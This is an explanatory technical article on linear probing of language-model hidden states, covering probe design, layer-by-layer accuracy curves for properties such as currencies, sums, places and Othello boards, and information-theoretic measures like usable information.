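# Linear probes in the early layers of language models, and other ways to read those layers

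## What is a linear probe, and what does it read?

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts one property of a text from the numbers a language model computes as it processes the text. The property might be the part of speech of a word, the truth of a sentence, or the currency of a country that the text mentions. Researchers train the probe after the model has been trained, and they leave the model unchanged. They usually train a separate probe at every layer to compare how well each layer predicts the property. For many properties, the scores are poor in the first layers and better in later ones. A poor score has more than one possible cause, and there are now several other methods for reading the same layers.

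### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Current models are mostly transformers, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as a stack. At the bottom, an embedding table turns each token into a vector. A series of layers (96 in GPT-3) then modifies the vectors, and at the top an unembedding matrix turns the final vector at each position into scores for the next token. The vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

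The vector that the model holds for one token position after a given layer is a hidden state, also called an activation. A layer adds to this vector and does not replace it:

h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + a(ℓ+1) + m(ℓ+1)

Here h(ℓ) is the hidden state after layer ℓ, and h(0) is the embedding. The terms a(ℓ+1) and m(ℓ+1) are the outputs of the next layer's attention and MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads cancel what earlier layers added.

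Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head takes a weighted mix of the vectors at other positions, multiplies it by a matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The MLP works on each position separately. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) gives the layer equations, in which the MLP's input is the stream after attention has added its output.

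This division of labour between attention and MLPs matters in the early layers, roughly the first third of the stack. For example, the last token of "United States" enters the model as the embedding of "States", the same vector as in "Baltic States". No MLP can distinguish the two until attention has brought in information from the previous word. Attention in these models uses only the current and earlier positions, so the last token of a name is the first position where information from the whole name can be combined. Probes for facts about a country, a person or a company therefore usually take their input there.

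### A probe for currencies

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, trained a probe of this kind on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They took their facts from *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), which lists each fact as a subject, relation and object, such as United States, currency, dollar. They kept only the facts for which GPT-J produced the object within 20 tokens when continuing a prompt about the fact. For each country left in the currency facts, they drew five passages that mention it from a Wikipedia corpus and cut each to at most 20 tokens. They then ran the model on each passage, stored the hidden state after every layer at the last token of the country's name, and labeled each stored vector with the country's currency. Recovering the object of a fact from its subject in this way is called attribute extraction.

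The probe itself is one line:

p(y | h) = softmax(Wh + b)

W has one row of weights for each currency. To score a currency, the probe multiplies that currency's row by the hidden state h and adds the currency's offset from b. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Training adjusts W and b to make the correct currencies more probable, while the language model's weights stay frozen. Each layer has its own W and b, trained from scratch.

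A hidden state often has more entries than there are training examples, so a linear classifier can fit its training labels perfectly without learning anything general. A probe should therefore be judged only by its score on held-out examples. Ghandeharioun and colleagues, who had fewer than 40 examples for six of their twelve relations, used three-fold cross-validation. They split the data into three parts and tested on each part after training on the other two.

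The choice of test examples also matters. If the test set contains new sentences about countries that were in the training set, the probe can succeed by recognising each country and using a memorised link to its currency. Testing on countries that were not in the training set prevents this. The same problem can arise whenever several examples share a source, and *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) addresses it by grouping its cross-validation by passage.

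Holding out countries also limits the probe, which can only predict currencies that occurred in training. If Japan is in the test set, the probe cannot predict the yen at any layer. *Patchscopes* reports a probe accuracy of exactly 0% on capital cities, which looks like the result of such a split, since almost every label applies to only one country.

Most claims about early layers rest on a plot of probe accuracy against layer. Some researchers summarize this curve with a few numbers. For two-way classifications, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) records the onset layer (the first to reach 60% accuracy) and the peak layer. Others want a single probe and use the best layer. *LUMOS* (2026) chooses that layer on a separate development set, so the choice doesn't inflate the test score.

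For currencies, Ghandeharioun and colleagues report a probe accuracy of 17.7% averaged over all layers, with a standard deviation of only 2.2 points. Given that narrow spread, the probe seems to have been poor in the early layers and not much better in later ones. Countries with their own currency may account for part of the low accuracy. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) also reports poor results for currencies, using a linear method with no trained classifier. It estimates a linear map from the subject's hidden state to the answer. The map found the right currency for 1 country in 10 at one setting of its scale and for none at two larger settings.

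### Where probes come from

According to Belinkov's review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), the first studies of this type date from 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on fixed word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Alain and Bengio proposed the layer-by-layer version in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They worked with image classifiers and compared their probes to thermometers that take the temperature at many places at once. They wanted to measure linear separability, which is how well flat boundaries can divide the classes.

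They had a practical reason to prefer linear probes. Fitting one is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a bad local optimum, and a difference between two layers reflects the layers and not the luck of the optimiser. (Overfitting remains possible, and they warned that it would make the measurements meaningless.)

In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, the probes' error on validation images was 0.99 at the input, 0.94 after the first of 16 blocks and 0.31 after the last. The decline was almost perfectly regular, which surprised Alain and Bengio because training directly pushes only the last layer to make the classes separable. They also probed a small digit-recognition network before any training. Its random layers lowered the probe's error from 8% to 2%, so a good score does not always reflect something that a model has learned.

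Probes for currency need not improve steadily from layer to layer the way the ResNet-50 probes did. Those probes predicted the same categories that the network was built to output. When GPT-J reaches the word "States", it has to predict the next word, which is seldom "dollar", so the currency need not become more separable in the later layers. In language models, probe accuracy often rises and then falls. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which probes for sentiment did best in the middle layers and lost accuracy toward the end.

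### Why anyone wants to read the early layers

Part of the motive is safety. Elhage and colleagues point out that developers and users keep discovering capabilities in models years after training, some of them harmful, and hope that explaining the internal computation would reveal them sooner. Such an explanation has to start with the early layers, because the computation starts there. In these layers, a model combines the tokens of a name and settles which person or place it refers to, and a mistake there passes to every later layer.

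These readings also have engineering uses. If a model's prediction is already fixed halfway through its layers, a system can stop there and skip the remaining computation. Belinkov describes a group that redesigned a question-answering model so that its lower layers process the question and the passage separately, because probing and other methods had indicated that lower layers deal mainly with local features of text. Both uses depend on accurate readings. An engineer who takes a low probe score to mean that a layer holds nothing of interest may remove something that later layers need.

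### Present, decodable, used

Accounts of probing results often conflate three claims that rest on different evidence: that the hidden state contains a property, that a linear probe can recover it, and that the model uses it.

A property is **present** in a hidden state if some calculation on the vector can determine it, or at least narrow it down. This is a weak requirement. If "Japan" is a single token, for example, its embedding alone identifies the country, and a table of currencies then gives the yen, so Japan's currency is present before the first layer runs.

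Alain and Bengio made the general point with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If Z is computed from Y, and Y from X, then Z cannot carry more information about X than Y does. In an image classifier, this means that no layer can hold more information about the picture than the layer below it. Alain and Bengio illustrated this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of its raw bytes, which contain at least as much information but which a person could not quickly recognize as a lion. In a language model, the theorem applies to the hidden states at all positions taken together. A probe reads only one position, where information can increase from layer to layer, as it does when attention brings information about "United" to the position of "States".

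A property is **linearly decodable** if a linear probe predicts it on examples outside the training set. Later work generalises this to **usable information**, which is how much a hidden state improves the predictions of a given family of decoders.

A linear probe can miss information that is present in a model's hidden states. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual linear output step. The MLP output reached about 95% accuracy, so the hidden states contained the information needed for the answer, but a linear probe on the same states reached only about 20%. In other training runs, the model happened to arrange its numbers in a circle, and the probe succeeded too. Saurez and colleagues argue that linear probes often work on ordinary language models because those models have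 a linear output step.

How a property is worded can also determine whether a probe succeeds. Lee and colleagues recount the case of a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes that classified the piece on a square as black or white were right 62–75% of the time. When the researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the perspective of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99% at layer 4 of the model's 7, even though the hidden states were unchanged.

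A probe may also score highly because it has learned the task itself, rather than read the answer from the layer. Belinkov describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, who trained probes on randomly assigned labels that the probes could only memorise. Linear probes mostly did much better on the real labels than on the random ones. For more complex probes the gap tended to be small, which suggests that part of their accuracy may come from memorising. This is the usual argument for keeping a probe linear, although a linear probe misses information that the layer holds in a nonlinear form.

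A model **uses** a property if changing that property in the hidden state changes what the model does. A probe cannot establish this, because its training never involves the model's output. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) trains a "fact probe" at the token of an entity, much like the currency probe, and takes high accuracy as a sign that the model has retrieved the fact by that layer. This inference seems premature, because the accuracy shows that a linear formula can compute the fact from the hidden state, but a later layer may not do anything similar. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) more cautiously treats a probe's score as independent of whether the model uses the information.

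Finding out whether a model uses a property that a probe reads takes an intervention, and the results so far are mixed. In one experiment that Belinkov reviews, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for the number of a verb's subject (singular or plural) to adjust a language model's hidden states, and the model got better at examples that test agreement. Elazar and colleagues instead erased properties such as part of speech, by repeatedly training linear probes and removing the directions they found. Some properties that probes had read with high accuracy mattered little to the model's predictions. The equivalent test for currencies would erase "dollar" at the token "States" and check whether the model can still complete a sentence about American money.

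Other methods don't use a linear classifier for each property. A vocabulary lens applies the model's own output step to an intermediate hidden state, sometimes after a learned correction, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Patching copies a hidden state into a run of the model on another prompt. In a Patchscope, that prompt, such as "The capital of X is", leads the model to put the content of the copied vector into words. A trained verbalizer is a language model that learns to take hidden states as input and describe them in ordinary text.

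## Which properties do linear probes read poorly in early layers?

Linear probes tend to do badly in the early layers on properties that a model must work out from several tokens, such as the sum of two numbers or the location of a landmark. They do well from the first layers on properties that a single token largely determines, such as which word it is or whether it is plural. In later layers, probe accuracy stays level through to the output for some properties and falls for others.

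### Sums and carries

Addition is a clean test because no single token of the prompt contains the answer. *Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and gets about 97% of additions right for numbers of up to six digits. The prompts had the form "Calculate: 123+456 = ". A separate probe at each layer read the hidden state of the last token, the space after the equals sign, from which the model generates the first token of its answer.

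One group of probes predicted the sum from ten candidates, such as 500 to 509. Their accuracy stayed close to chance up to layer 8, rose slowly at first and then sharply around layer 16, and stayed near 100% from layer 19 on. Other probes predicted whether the addition carries a 1 in the ones, tens or hundreds place, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. Their accuracy rose steadily from around layer 14 and was near 100% by layer 19 for every place.

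Yan also trained probes on the individual digits of three-digit sums. These became reliably accurate only in the last few layers, after about layer 28, which Yan interprets as a later stage of processing where the model turns a finished sum into digits. The evidence for a separate stage seems weak. Sums from 500 to 509 differ only in their last digit, so a probe that distinguishes them is reading the ones digit, and it succeeds about nine layers earlier. The digit probes also had a harder task and less data, with 1,000 problems covering three-digit sums in general, compared with 4,000 problems covering ten sums for the other probe.

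Linear probes could read which of the two numbers in an addition was larger several layers before they could read the sum. Yan trained another set of probes to tell a+b from b+a and a+a, where a is the larger number. Yan describes this as recognising the structure of the formula, but telling 45+23 from 23+45 requires comparing the two numbers. These probes did well even in early layers and peaked around layer 10. When trained on two-digit numbers and tested on four-digit ones, they reached nearly 100% accuracy by layer 14.

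### The number of tokens still to come

In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict how many more tokens a model will write before its answer ends. They plotted the error by layer for one model, Qwen3-4B, as it solved grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset. The average error was high in the early layers, fell through the middle third of the stack and leveled off at around 80 tokens in the upper third. At layer 0, where the probe reads only the current token's embedding, it did far worse than a probe that reads all layers at once, so the current token alone carries little information about the remaining length.

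Whether an error of 80 tokens is large depends on how long the answers are. On the same problems with Llama-3.1-8B, always guessing the median was off by 70 tokens on average, while a probe on all layers together was off by 37. Some of that advantage may come from fairly shallow cues. For predictions made at the end of the prompt, a regression on the question's length and vocabulary achieved about half of the probe's improvement over guessing the median.

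### Places, dates and truth

The best-known curves of this shape come from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023). Gurnee and Tegmark assembled six datasets of roughly 20,000 to 40,000 names each, covering places, historical figures, works of entertainment and news headlines. They ran the names through Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and through the smaller Pythia models. They then used linear regressions to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, from the hidden state at the last token of each name.

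Each regression's score is its R², the share of the variation in the true values that its predictions account for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. R² rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then plateaued. At 60% of the depth of Llama-2-70B, it was 0.91 for places around the world, 0.84 for the death years of historical figures and 0.75 for the dates of headlines, but only 0.36 for places within New York City.

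The New York result now looks like weaker evidence of a map. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reproduced the published score for Llama-2-7B (0.218 against 0.219), then fitted models using only counts of the short text sequences (n-grams) in the names. The comparison could not distinguish a spatial representation of the city from cues in the wording, such as the street name in "Borden Avenue Bridge". If the probes rely on such cues, a curve that rises through the early layers may show only that the last token has picked up information from the other words in the name.

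An earlier check by Gurnee and Tegmark supports the same conclusion. They withheld a whole borough from training and measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to a target's true location than it put the target. With Llama-2-70B, the share was 43%, where chance is 50%. When they withheld whole countries from the world dataset, it was 16%. The world curve therefore has better support than the city curve, though the share fell to 7% when the training data included places in the target's country.

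Marks and Tegmark (2023) concluded in *The Geometry of Truth* that sufficiently large models represent the truth of statements linearly, and they traced the representation to certain hidden states. Lee and colleagues list this paper among the studies that found the clearest linear separation at intermediate layers. They also cite a comparison by Agarwal and colleagues in which linear probes for truthfulness, hallucination, refusal, sycophancy, persuasion and pessimism worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model.

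### Words and their grammatical forms

The curves for token identity are nearly the reverse of these. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the input token from its hidden state. Each probe multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, adds an offset and compares the result with every row of the model's embedding table. Across Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two text-embedding models, accuracy was highest in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest around mid-depth, partly recovered, and dropped again near the output.

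The high start is expected because the residual stream begins as the token's embedding and the first layers have added little to it. The recovery is harder to reconcile with the common view that a model gradually replaces information about wording with information about meaning.

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, asked a similar question about whole words in 25 models. One set of probes predicted a word's lexeme, which is its dictionary form (*walk* for *walked*), and another predicted its inflection, such as past tense or plural. When a word consisted of several tokens, they used the last one. A selection of their results for English shows how the accuracy of linear probes, in percent, changes with relative depth:

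| Model (layers) | Property | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base (12) | Lexeme | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| GPT-2 XL (48) | Lexeme | 90.6 | 82.7 | 73.7 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B (26) | Lexeme | 94.4 | 81.7 | 69.4 | 79.2 | 72.8 |
| Llama-3-8B (32) | Lexeme | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 |
| GPT-2 XL (48) | Inflection | 92.9 | 97.4 | 97.3 | 94.6 | 91.5 |
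| Llama-3-8B (32) | Inflection | 91.2 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 97.6 | 96.2 |

Li and Subramani summarise the lexeme results as a decline in accuracy with depth. Accuracy falls at every step in BERT, GPT-2 and Pythia, but in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 it is lower at half depth than at three quarters. This looks like the mid-depth valley that Rizwan and colleagues found for tokens. The steady decline may be typical mainly of older models.

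Inflection remains easy to read throughout, but the first figure in each of those rows may overstate how readable it is. Li and Subramani ran Hewitt and Liang's random-label control, which assigns one random label to each word form. At 0% depth in Llama-3-8B, the control probe scored about 87%, only 4 points below the probe for real inflections, so a probe that memorised which word forms are plural could do nearly as well there. At 25% depth, the gap was 52 points. By this stricter measure, inflection also becomes more readable after the first layers, even though raw accuracy hardly changes.

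### What happens toward the output

Probe accuracy for several properties falls in the later layers. In Yan's addition experiments, accuracy for a carry in the hundreds place peaked around layer 19 or 20 of 32, dropped noticeably and then recovered a little. Accuracy for the order of the two numbers declined gradually after its peak. Probes for inflection lose about 1 point in the later layers of Llama-3-8B and 6 points in those of GPT-2 XL. Probes for sentiment do best in the middle layers and lose accuracy toward the end.

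Yan suggests that later layers may partly obscure a result the model no longer needs by adding other information to the residual stream. The carries fit this account, and so does the sum, for which probe accuracy stays near 100% up to the point where the model has to output it. Places and dates fit less well, because a model that has just read "Caspian Sea" rarely needs the latitude to predict the next word, yet Gurnee and Tegmark found that probe accuracy plateaued without a marked fall.

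The late decline is also hard to reconcile with theory. The mathematical arguments for why language models should represent properties linearly apply to the final layer, just before the unembedding matrix, but experiments often find that linear structure is clearest in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues treat this as an open problem.

The next table puts the curves side by side, from properties of the surface text to properties that take more computation. Percentages are accuracies.

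| Property | Model and token | Early layers | Middle layers | Near the output | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token identity | Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and others; every token | Best | Worst | Partial recovery, then a drop | Rizwan and colleagues |
| Lexeme | Llama-3-8B (32 layers); last token of the word | 86% at the start | 80% at half depth | 75% | Li and Subramani |
| Inflection | Same | 91% at the start, 97% by 25% depth | 97% at half depth | 96% | Li and Subramani |
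| Which of two numbers comes first | Llama-3-8B-Instruct (32 layers); last token of the prompt | High, with a peak around layer 10 | Gradual decline | Below the peak | Yan |
| Carry in the hundreds place | Same | Low | Climbs from layer 14 to nearly 100% at layer 19 | Falls, then recovers slightly | Yan |
| Sum, from ten candidates | Same | Near chance up to layer 8 | Sharp rise around layer 16 | Near 100% | Yan |
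| Places and dates | Llama-2 and Pythia; last token of the name | Low but rising | Plateau from about half depth | Plateau | Gurnee and Tegmark |
| Tokens still to come | Qwen3-4B; tokens of the answer | High error | Error falls | Error flat at about 80 tokens | Merzouk and colleagues |
| Truthfulness, refusal and similar | A 28-layer model | Weaker | Best at layer 15 | Weaker | Lee and colleagues, citing Agarwal and colleagues |

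Linear probes in early layers read sums, carries and remaining length poorly, and they have the same problem to a lesser degree with places and dates. They can read token identity. For inflection, the result depends on whether we measure the probe's raw accuracy or the gap between its accuracy and the control's.

### Model, prompt and token position

Probe accuracy for the same property can change with depth in quite different ways, depending on the set-up. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, Li and Subramani's probes identified the lexeme of a French word only 54% of the time at 0% depth, but 94% of the time at 25% depth. In Goldfish French, a small model trained entirely on French text, accuracy started at 89% and then fell. A likely reason is that Qwen's tokenizer splits many French words into pieces, and the last piece alone doesn't identify the word. Even a property as superficial as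 word identity can therefore look unreadable at first if the word spans several tokens.

Gurnee and Tegmark got more accurate predictions from larger models, and much better ones from Llama-2 than from Pythia. They suspect the reason is the amount of training text, which was 2 trillion tokens for Llama-2 and 300 billion for Pythia. Yan found broadly the same order of events in Mistral-7B-Instruct as in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but at different layers, so a layer number from one model is a poor guide to another.

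Asking Llama-2-70B for a place's latitude and longitude hardly changed Gurnee and Tegmark's probe scores. This fits their intuition that training pushes a model to prepare, at any name, for whatever question might follow. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores more than they expected. Writing the name in capitals also lowered them, but less. Capitals probably change how the tokenizer splits a name, which makes it harder for the model to recognise.

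Moving the probe by one token can also help. Gurnee and Tegmark predicted the dates of headlines more accurately from a period placed after the headline than from its last word. They suggest that the model stores a summary of a sentence at the period. Averaging over tokens can also change how results vary across layers. Rizwan and colleagues tested whether a sentence's vector lies closer to a paraphrase than to a sentence that shares its words but not its meaning. The success rate often dipped in the middle layers and then recovered when they averaged vectors over all tokens, but tended to stagnate or improve slowly in those layers when they used only the last token.

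### Disagreements about the best layer

Studies disagree most sharply about the middle layers. According to Rizwan and colleagues, Skean and colleagues (2025) found that transformers compress their input most strongly at intermediate depth and that these layers provide the strongest representations. Rizwan and colleagues also found the strongest compression there, but they found weaker representations. They used a standard set of sentence-embedding tests, which includes classification with a linear probe. On most types of test, scores rose at first, fell at roughly 40–60% of the depth and then recovered. The best layers were usually among the last few, though not always the very last.

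Agarwal and colleagues could best read truthfulness and sycophancy at layer 15 of 28, which is at 54% of the depth and inside that weak stretch. The two results can both be right, because a layer that is poor for comparing the meanings of whole sentences may still be good for reading one particular property. But they rule out choosing a layer by relative depth alone. Lee and colleagues argue that any claim of linear representation should name the model, layer, property and dataset, and the curves here support this.

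The choice of decoder may also affect which layers seem most informative about remaining length. Shahout and colleagues (2024) reported that layers 8 to 15 were the most informative, using a nonlinear classifier that sorted the remaining length into bins. Merzouk and colleagues used a linear regression and found no such peak in the middle layers; the error fell, then stayed level through the upper third. They think the location of the signal depends on the set-up, so for their main experiments they joined the hidden states from every layer into one long vector instead of picking a layer. In Qwen3-4B, a linear probe on that vector had a lower error than the probe on any single layer.

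## What does a low probe score show?

A low probe score shows that one kind of decoder, trained on one set of labelled examples, could not predict a property from one vector. The vector may still contain the property in a form that this decoder cannot read, or the decoder may have had too few examples to find it. For example, Yan's addition probes, which read the last token of the prompt, stayed close to chance up to layer 8 of 32, even though the prompt contains the two numbers that determine the sum.

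### Information does not grow with depth

Let H(ℓ) stand for the hidden states at all token positions after layer ℓ. The next layer computes H(ℓ+1) from H(ℓ) and nothing else, so the data processing inequality applies at every step. For any property Y of the text,

I(Y; text) ≥ I(Y; H(0)) ≥ I(Y; H(1)) ≥ … ≥ I(Y; H(L))

where L is the number of layers and I is mutual information, the number of bits by which one thing reduces uncertainty about another for a reader with unlimited computing power. By this measure, no later layer can be better than an early one.

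Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, took the argument further for BERT, a language model that reads a sentence in both directions. They assumed that BERT never produces the same vector for two different words in context. They consider this mild, because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors. If so, some function can turn the vectors back into the sentence, which means the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, whatever a probe scores.

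Attention can still add information to the vector at a single position. Pimentel and colleagues make their assumption about single vectors, so their reasoning suggests that most of this information could arrive in the first layer. After one layer of attention, the vector at "States" would differ for every possible preceding text, and so would identify that text in principle. By the same logic, the vector at Yan's last token would contain both numbers after layer 1, and missing information would not explain the near-chance scores up to layer 8. But the argument ignores the limited precision of real computers, so some of that information may be too faint for any decoder to recover.

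### Usable information

Mutual information therefore cannot explain why probe scores rise with depth. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that can, because it depends on who is reading. They restrict the reader to a family V of decoders, such as all linear probes. A decoder f in the family either receives the hidden state h and returns probabilities for Y, or receives nothing (∅) and returns fixed probabilities. The best average losses in the two cases are

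H_V(Y | ∅) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f[∅](y)]

H_V(Y | h) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f[h](y)]

and the usable information, which they call predictive V-information, is the difference:

I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | h)

E is the average over examples. (Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, since the best decoder may exist only as a limit.) If Yan's ten candidate sums are equally common, the loss without h is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. A probe that does no better gains 0 bits, and one that gives the right sum a probability near 1 gains almost 3.32 bits.

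The family V must include decoders that ignore h, so that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If V consists of linear regressions with normally distributed errors, usable information equals R² times the total variance of Y. Gurnee and Tegmark's R² curves for places and dates are therefore also curves of usable information, scaled by a factor that is the same at every layer.

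Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. A reader with unlimited computing power can learn as much from it as from the original, but an ordinary text classifier can learn almost nothing until someone decrypts it. Similarly, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a network's representation may hold much total information about a property but little usable information, if it encodes the property in a highly nonlinear way. On this account, a rising curve shows how far the model has converted the property into a form the probe can read.

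A variant measures what a layer adds to something simpler. *Conditional probing* (2021) trains one probe on a baseline vector, padded with zeros, and another on the baseline and the layer's hidden state together. The difference in loss is the usable information that the layer provides beyond the baseline. For currencies, the baseline could be the embedding of "States". Training separate probes on the baseline and the layer, then subtracting their scores, can mislead. If the embedding gives the answer in half of the cases and a later layer gives it in the other half, the two scores are equal even though the layer adds a lot.

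### A two-coordinate example

Suppose a hidden state h has two coordinates, a and b, which are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. The property is their product, y = ab. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, the standard example of a pattern that no linear classifier can learn. Without h, the best prediction is 50% for each label, which gives a loss of 1 bit.

A linear probe computes a score z = w₁a + w₂b + c and pays a loss of log₂(1 + e^(−yz)). The average of yz over the four equally likely states is

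E[ab(w₁a + w₂b + c)] = w₁E[b] + w₂E[a] + cE[ab] = 0

because a² and b² are always 1 and the remaining averages vanish. The loss is a convex function of yz, so its average cannot be lower than its value at the average of yz, which is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The best linear probe sets all its weights to zero, and its usable information is 0 bits.

If we add the product term to the family, we can set z = w₃ab. As w₃ grows, the loss approaches zero, so the usable information is 1 bit. The hidden state has not changed, and the mutual information is still 1 bit.

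An MLP can compute the product ab for the probe with two rectifiers, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones, and ab = ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) − 1 for these values. If a layer writes the result into the residual stream as a third coordinate, a linear probe on (a, b, ab) can recover the full bit. Probe scores would then jump from chance to perfect at that layer, although the layer added no new information about the input.

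A linear probe trained to minimize log loss can miss the highest accuracy that a linear probe could reach. A flat boundary that separates (+1, +1) from the other three states labels 75% of the cases correctly, but a probe trained on log loss ends up with zero weights and 50% accuracy. Researchers who use different training objectives may therefore report different scores for the same layer, even with unlimited data.

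### Othello

The Othello model mentioned earlier is a real case of this problem. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an 8-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token was the name of a square. The training data contained no boards, but only 0.01% of the model's top predictions were illegal moves. Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty.

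Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, compared with 27–29% on an untrained network, so training had helped them only a little. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong only 11.3% of the time after layer 1 and 1.7% after layer 7. Li and colleagues concluded that any internal representation of the board did not have a simple linear form.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same model but changed the labels to "mine" and "yours", which made linear probes almost perfectly accurate. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found the same in an 8-layer model they trained themselves. The table gives accuracy in percent after each layer.

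| Layer | Linear probe; black, white, empty | Linear probe; mine, yours, empty | Probe with one hidden layer; black, white, empty | Probe with one hidden layer; black, white, empty; untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Hazineh and colleagues | Hazineh and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
| 1 | 75.7 | 90.8 | 88.7 | 74.5 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 94.8 | 92.5 | 74.6 |
| 3 | 75.7 | 97.1 | 95.2 | 74.5 |
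| 4 | 75.7 | 98.3 | 96.6 | 74.2 |
| 5 | 75.6 | 99.1 | 97.6 | 74.0 |
| 6 | 75.4 | 99.5 | 98.2 | 73.8 |
| 7 | 74.9 | 99.5 | 98.3 | 73.8 |
| 8 | 74.9 | 99.5 | 95.4 | 73.6 |

The colour of a piece has the same structure as the XOR example. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let p be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. With black as +1 and white as −1, the colour is mp. A linear probe can read m from the hidden state but cannot multiply it by p, whereas a probe with a hidden layer can.

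The linear probes that scored about 75% for colour probably recovered almost no information about colour. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty, so a probe that separated occupied squares from empty ones perfectly and guessed the colours at random would be right about 76% of the time. Occupancy is easy to read, since a square stays occupied once someone has played on it. Nanda and colleagues could tell empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention, before its MLP.

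The papers disagree about layer numbers. Lee and colleagues describe a 7-layer model in which probe accuracy reaches 99% at layer 4, but the original papers describe 8 layers. Nanda and colleagues list an accuracy of 90.9% for the embedding, before any layer, which cannot be right because the embedding depends only on the latest move. If Nanda and colleagues' first column stands for layer 1 instead, their figures match those of Hazineh and colleagues almost exactly, and the 99% would be at layer 5.

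The model also uses the representation that the new labels revealed. When Nanda and colleagues added a probe's direction to the residual stream to change a piece's owner, the model mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of wrong moves per test case from 2.7 to 0.10, slightly below the 0.12 that Li and colleagues got with nonlinear edits. But a high probe score doesn't guarantee that the model uses what the probe reads. Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time and found almost no effect in the last two layers, where probe accuracy was near its peak. In a 1-layer model, a linear probe could read the board, but edits did nothing.

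### Labels, training data and regularisation

In the Othello case, the researchers found the better labels by thinking about the game. A probe can't suggest better labels, because it tests only for the ones it is trained on. Nanda and colleagues later found that the model also represents which pieces the latest move flipped. That information was just as readable when earlier researchers probed the model, but nobody had probed for it.

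A probe's score also depends on the form of the answer it has to predict. Lee and colleagues collect counterexamples to linear representation, including a finding that GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. A linear classifier with one row of weights per day can still identify the day, because a straight line can separate each of the seven points from the other six. A linear regression that predicts the day's number from 1 to 7 would do poorly on the same vectors, because Sunday and Monday are neighbours on the circle but far apart as numbers.

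Lack of data usually makes a property look less readable than it is. Usable information is defined by the best decoder in the family, but a researcher has only the decoder that training found, which normally has a higher loss on new examples. Xu and colleagues proved a bound on the error in estimating usable information from a finite sample. The bound grows with the complexity of the family, and halving it typically takes four times as many examples. The probes of Nanda and colleagues needed around 100,000 training samples to converge, while some of the relations in *Patchscopes* had fewer than 40 examples.

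Probes can underestimate information by enough to produce impossible results. Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much information BERT's vectors and fastText's fixed word vectors hold about part of speech in eleven languages. BERT's vectors determine the word, so in theory they must hold at least as much of this information as fastText's. But the estimate for BERT was lower in six languages, with the largest gap, 0.13 bits, in Turkish. This happened even though they trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. They attribute it to finite training sets.

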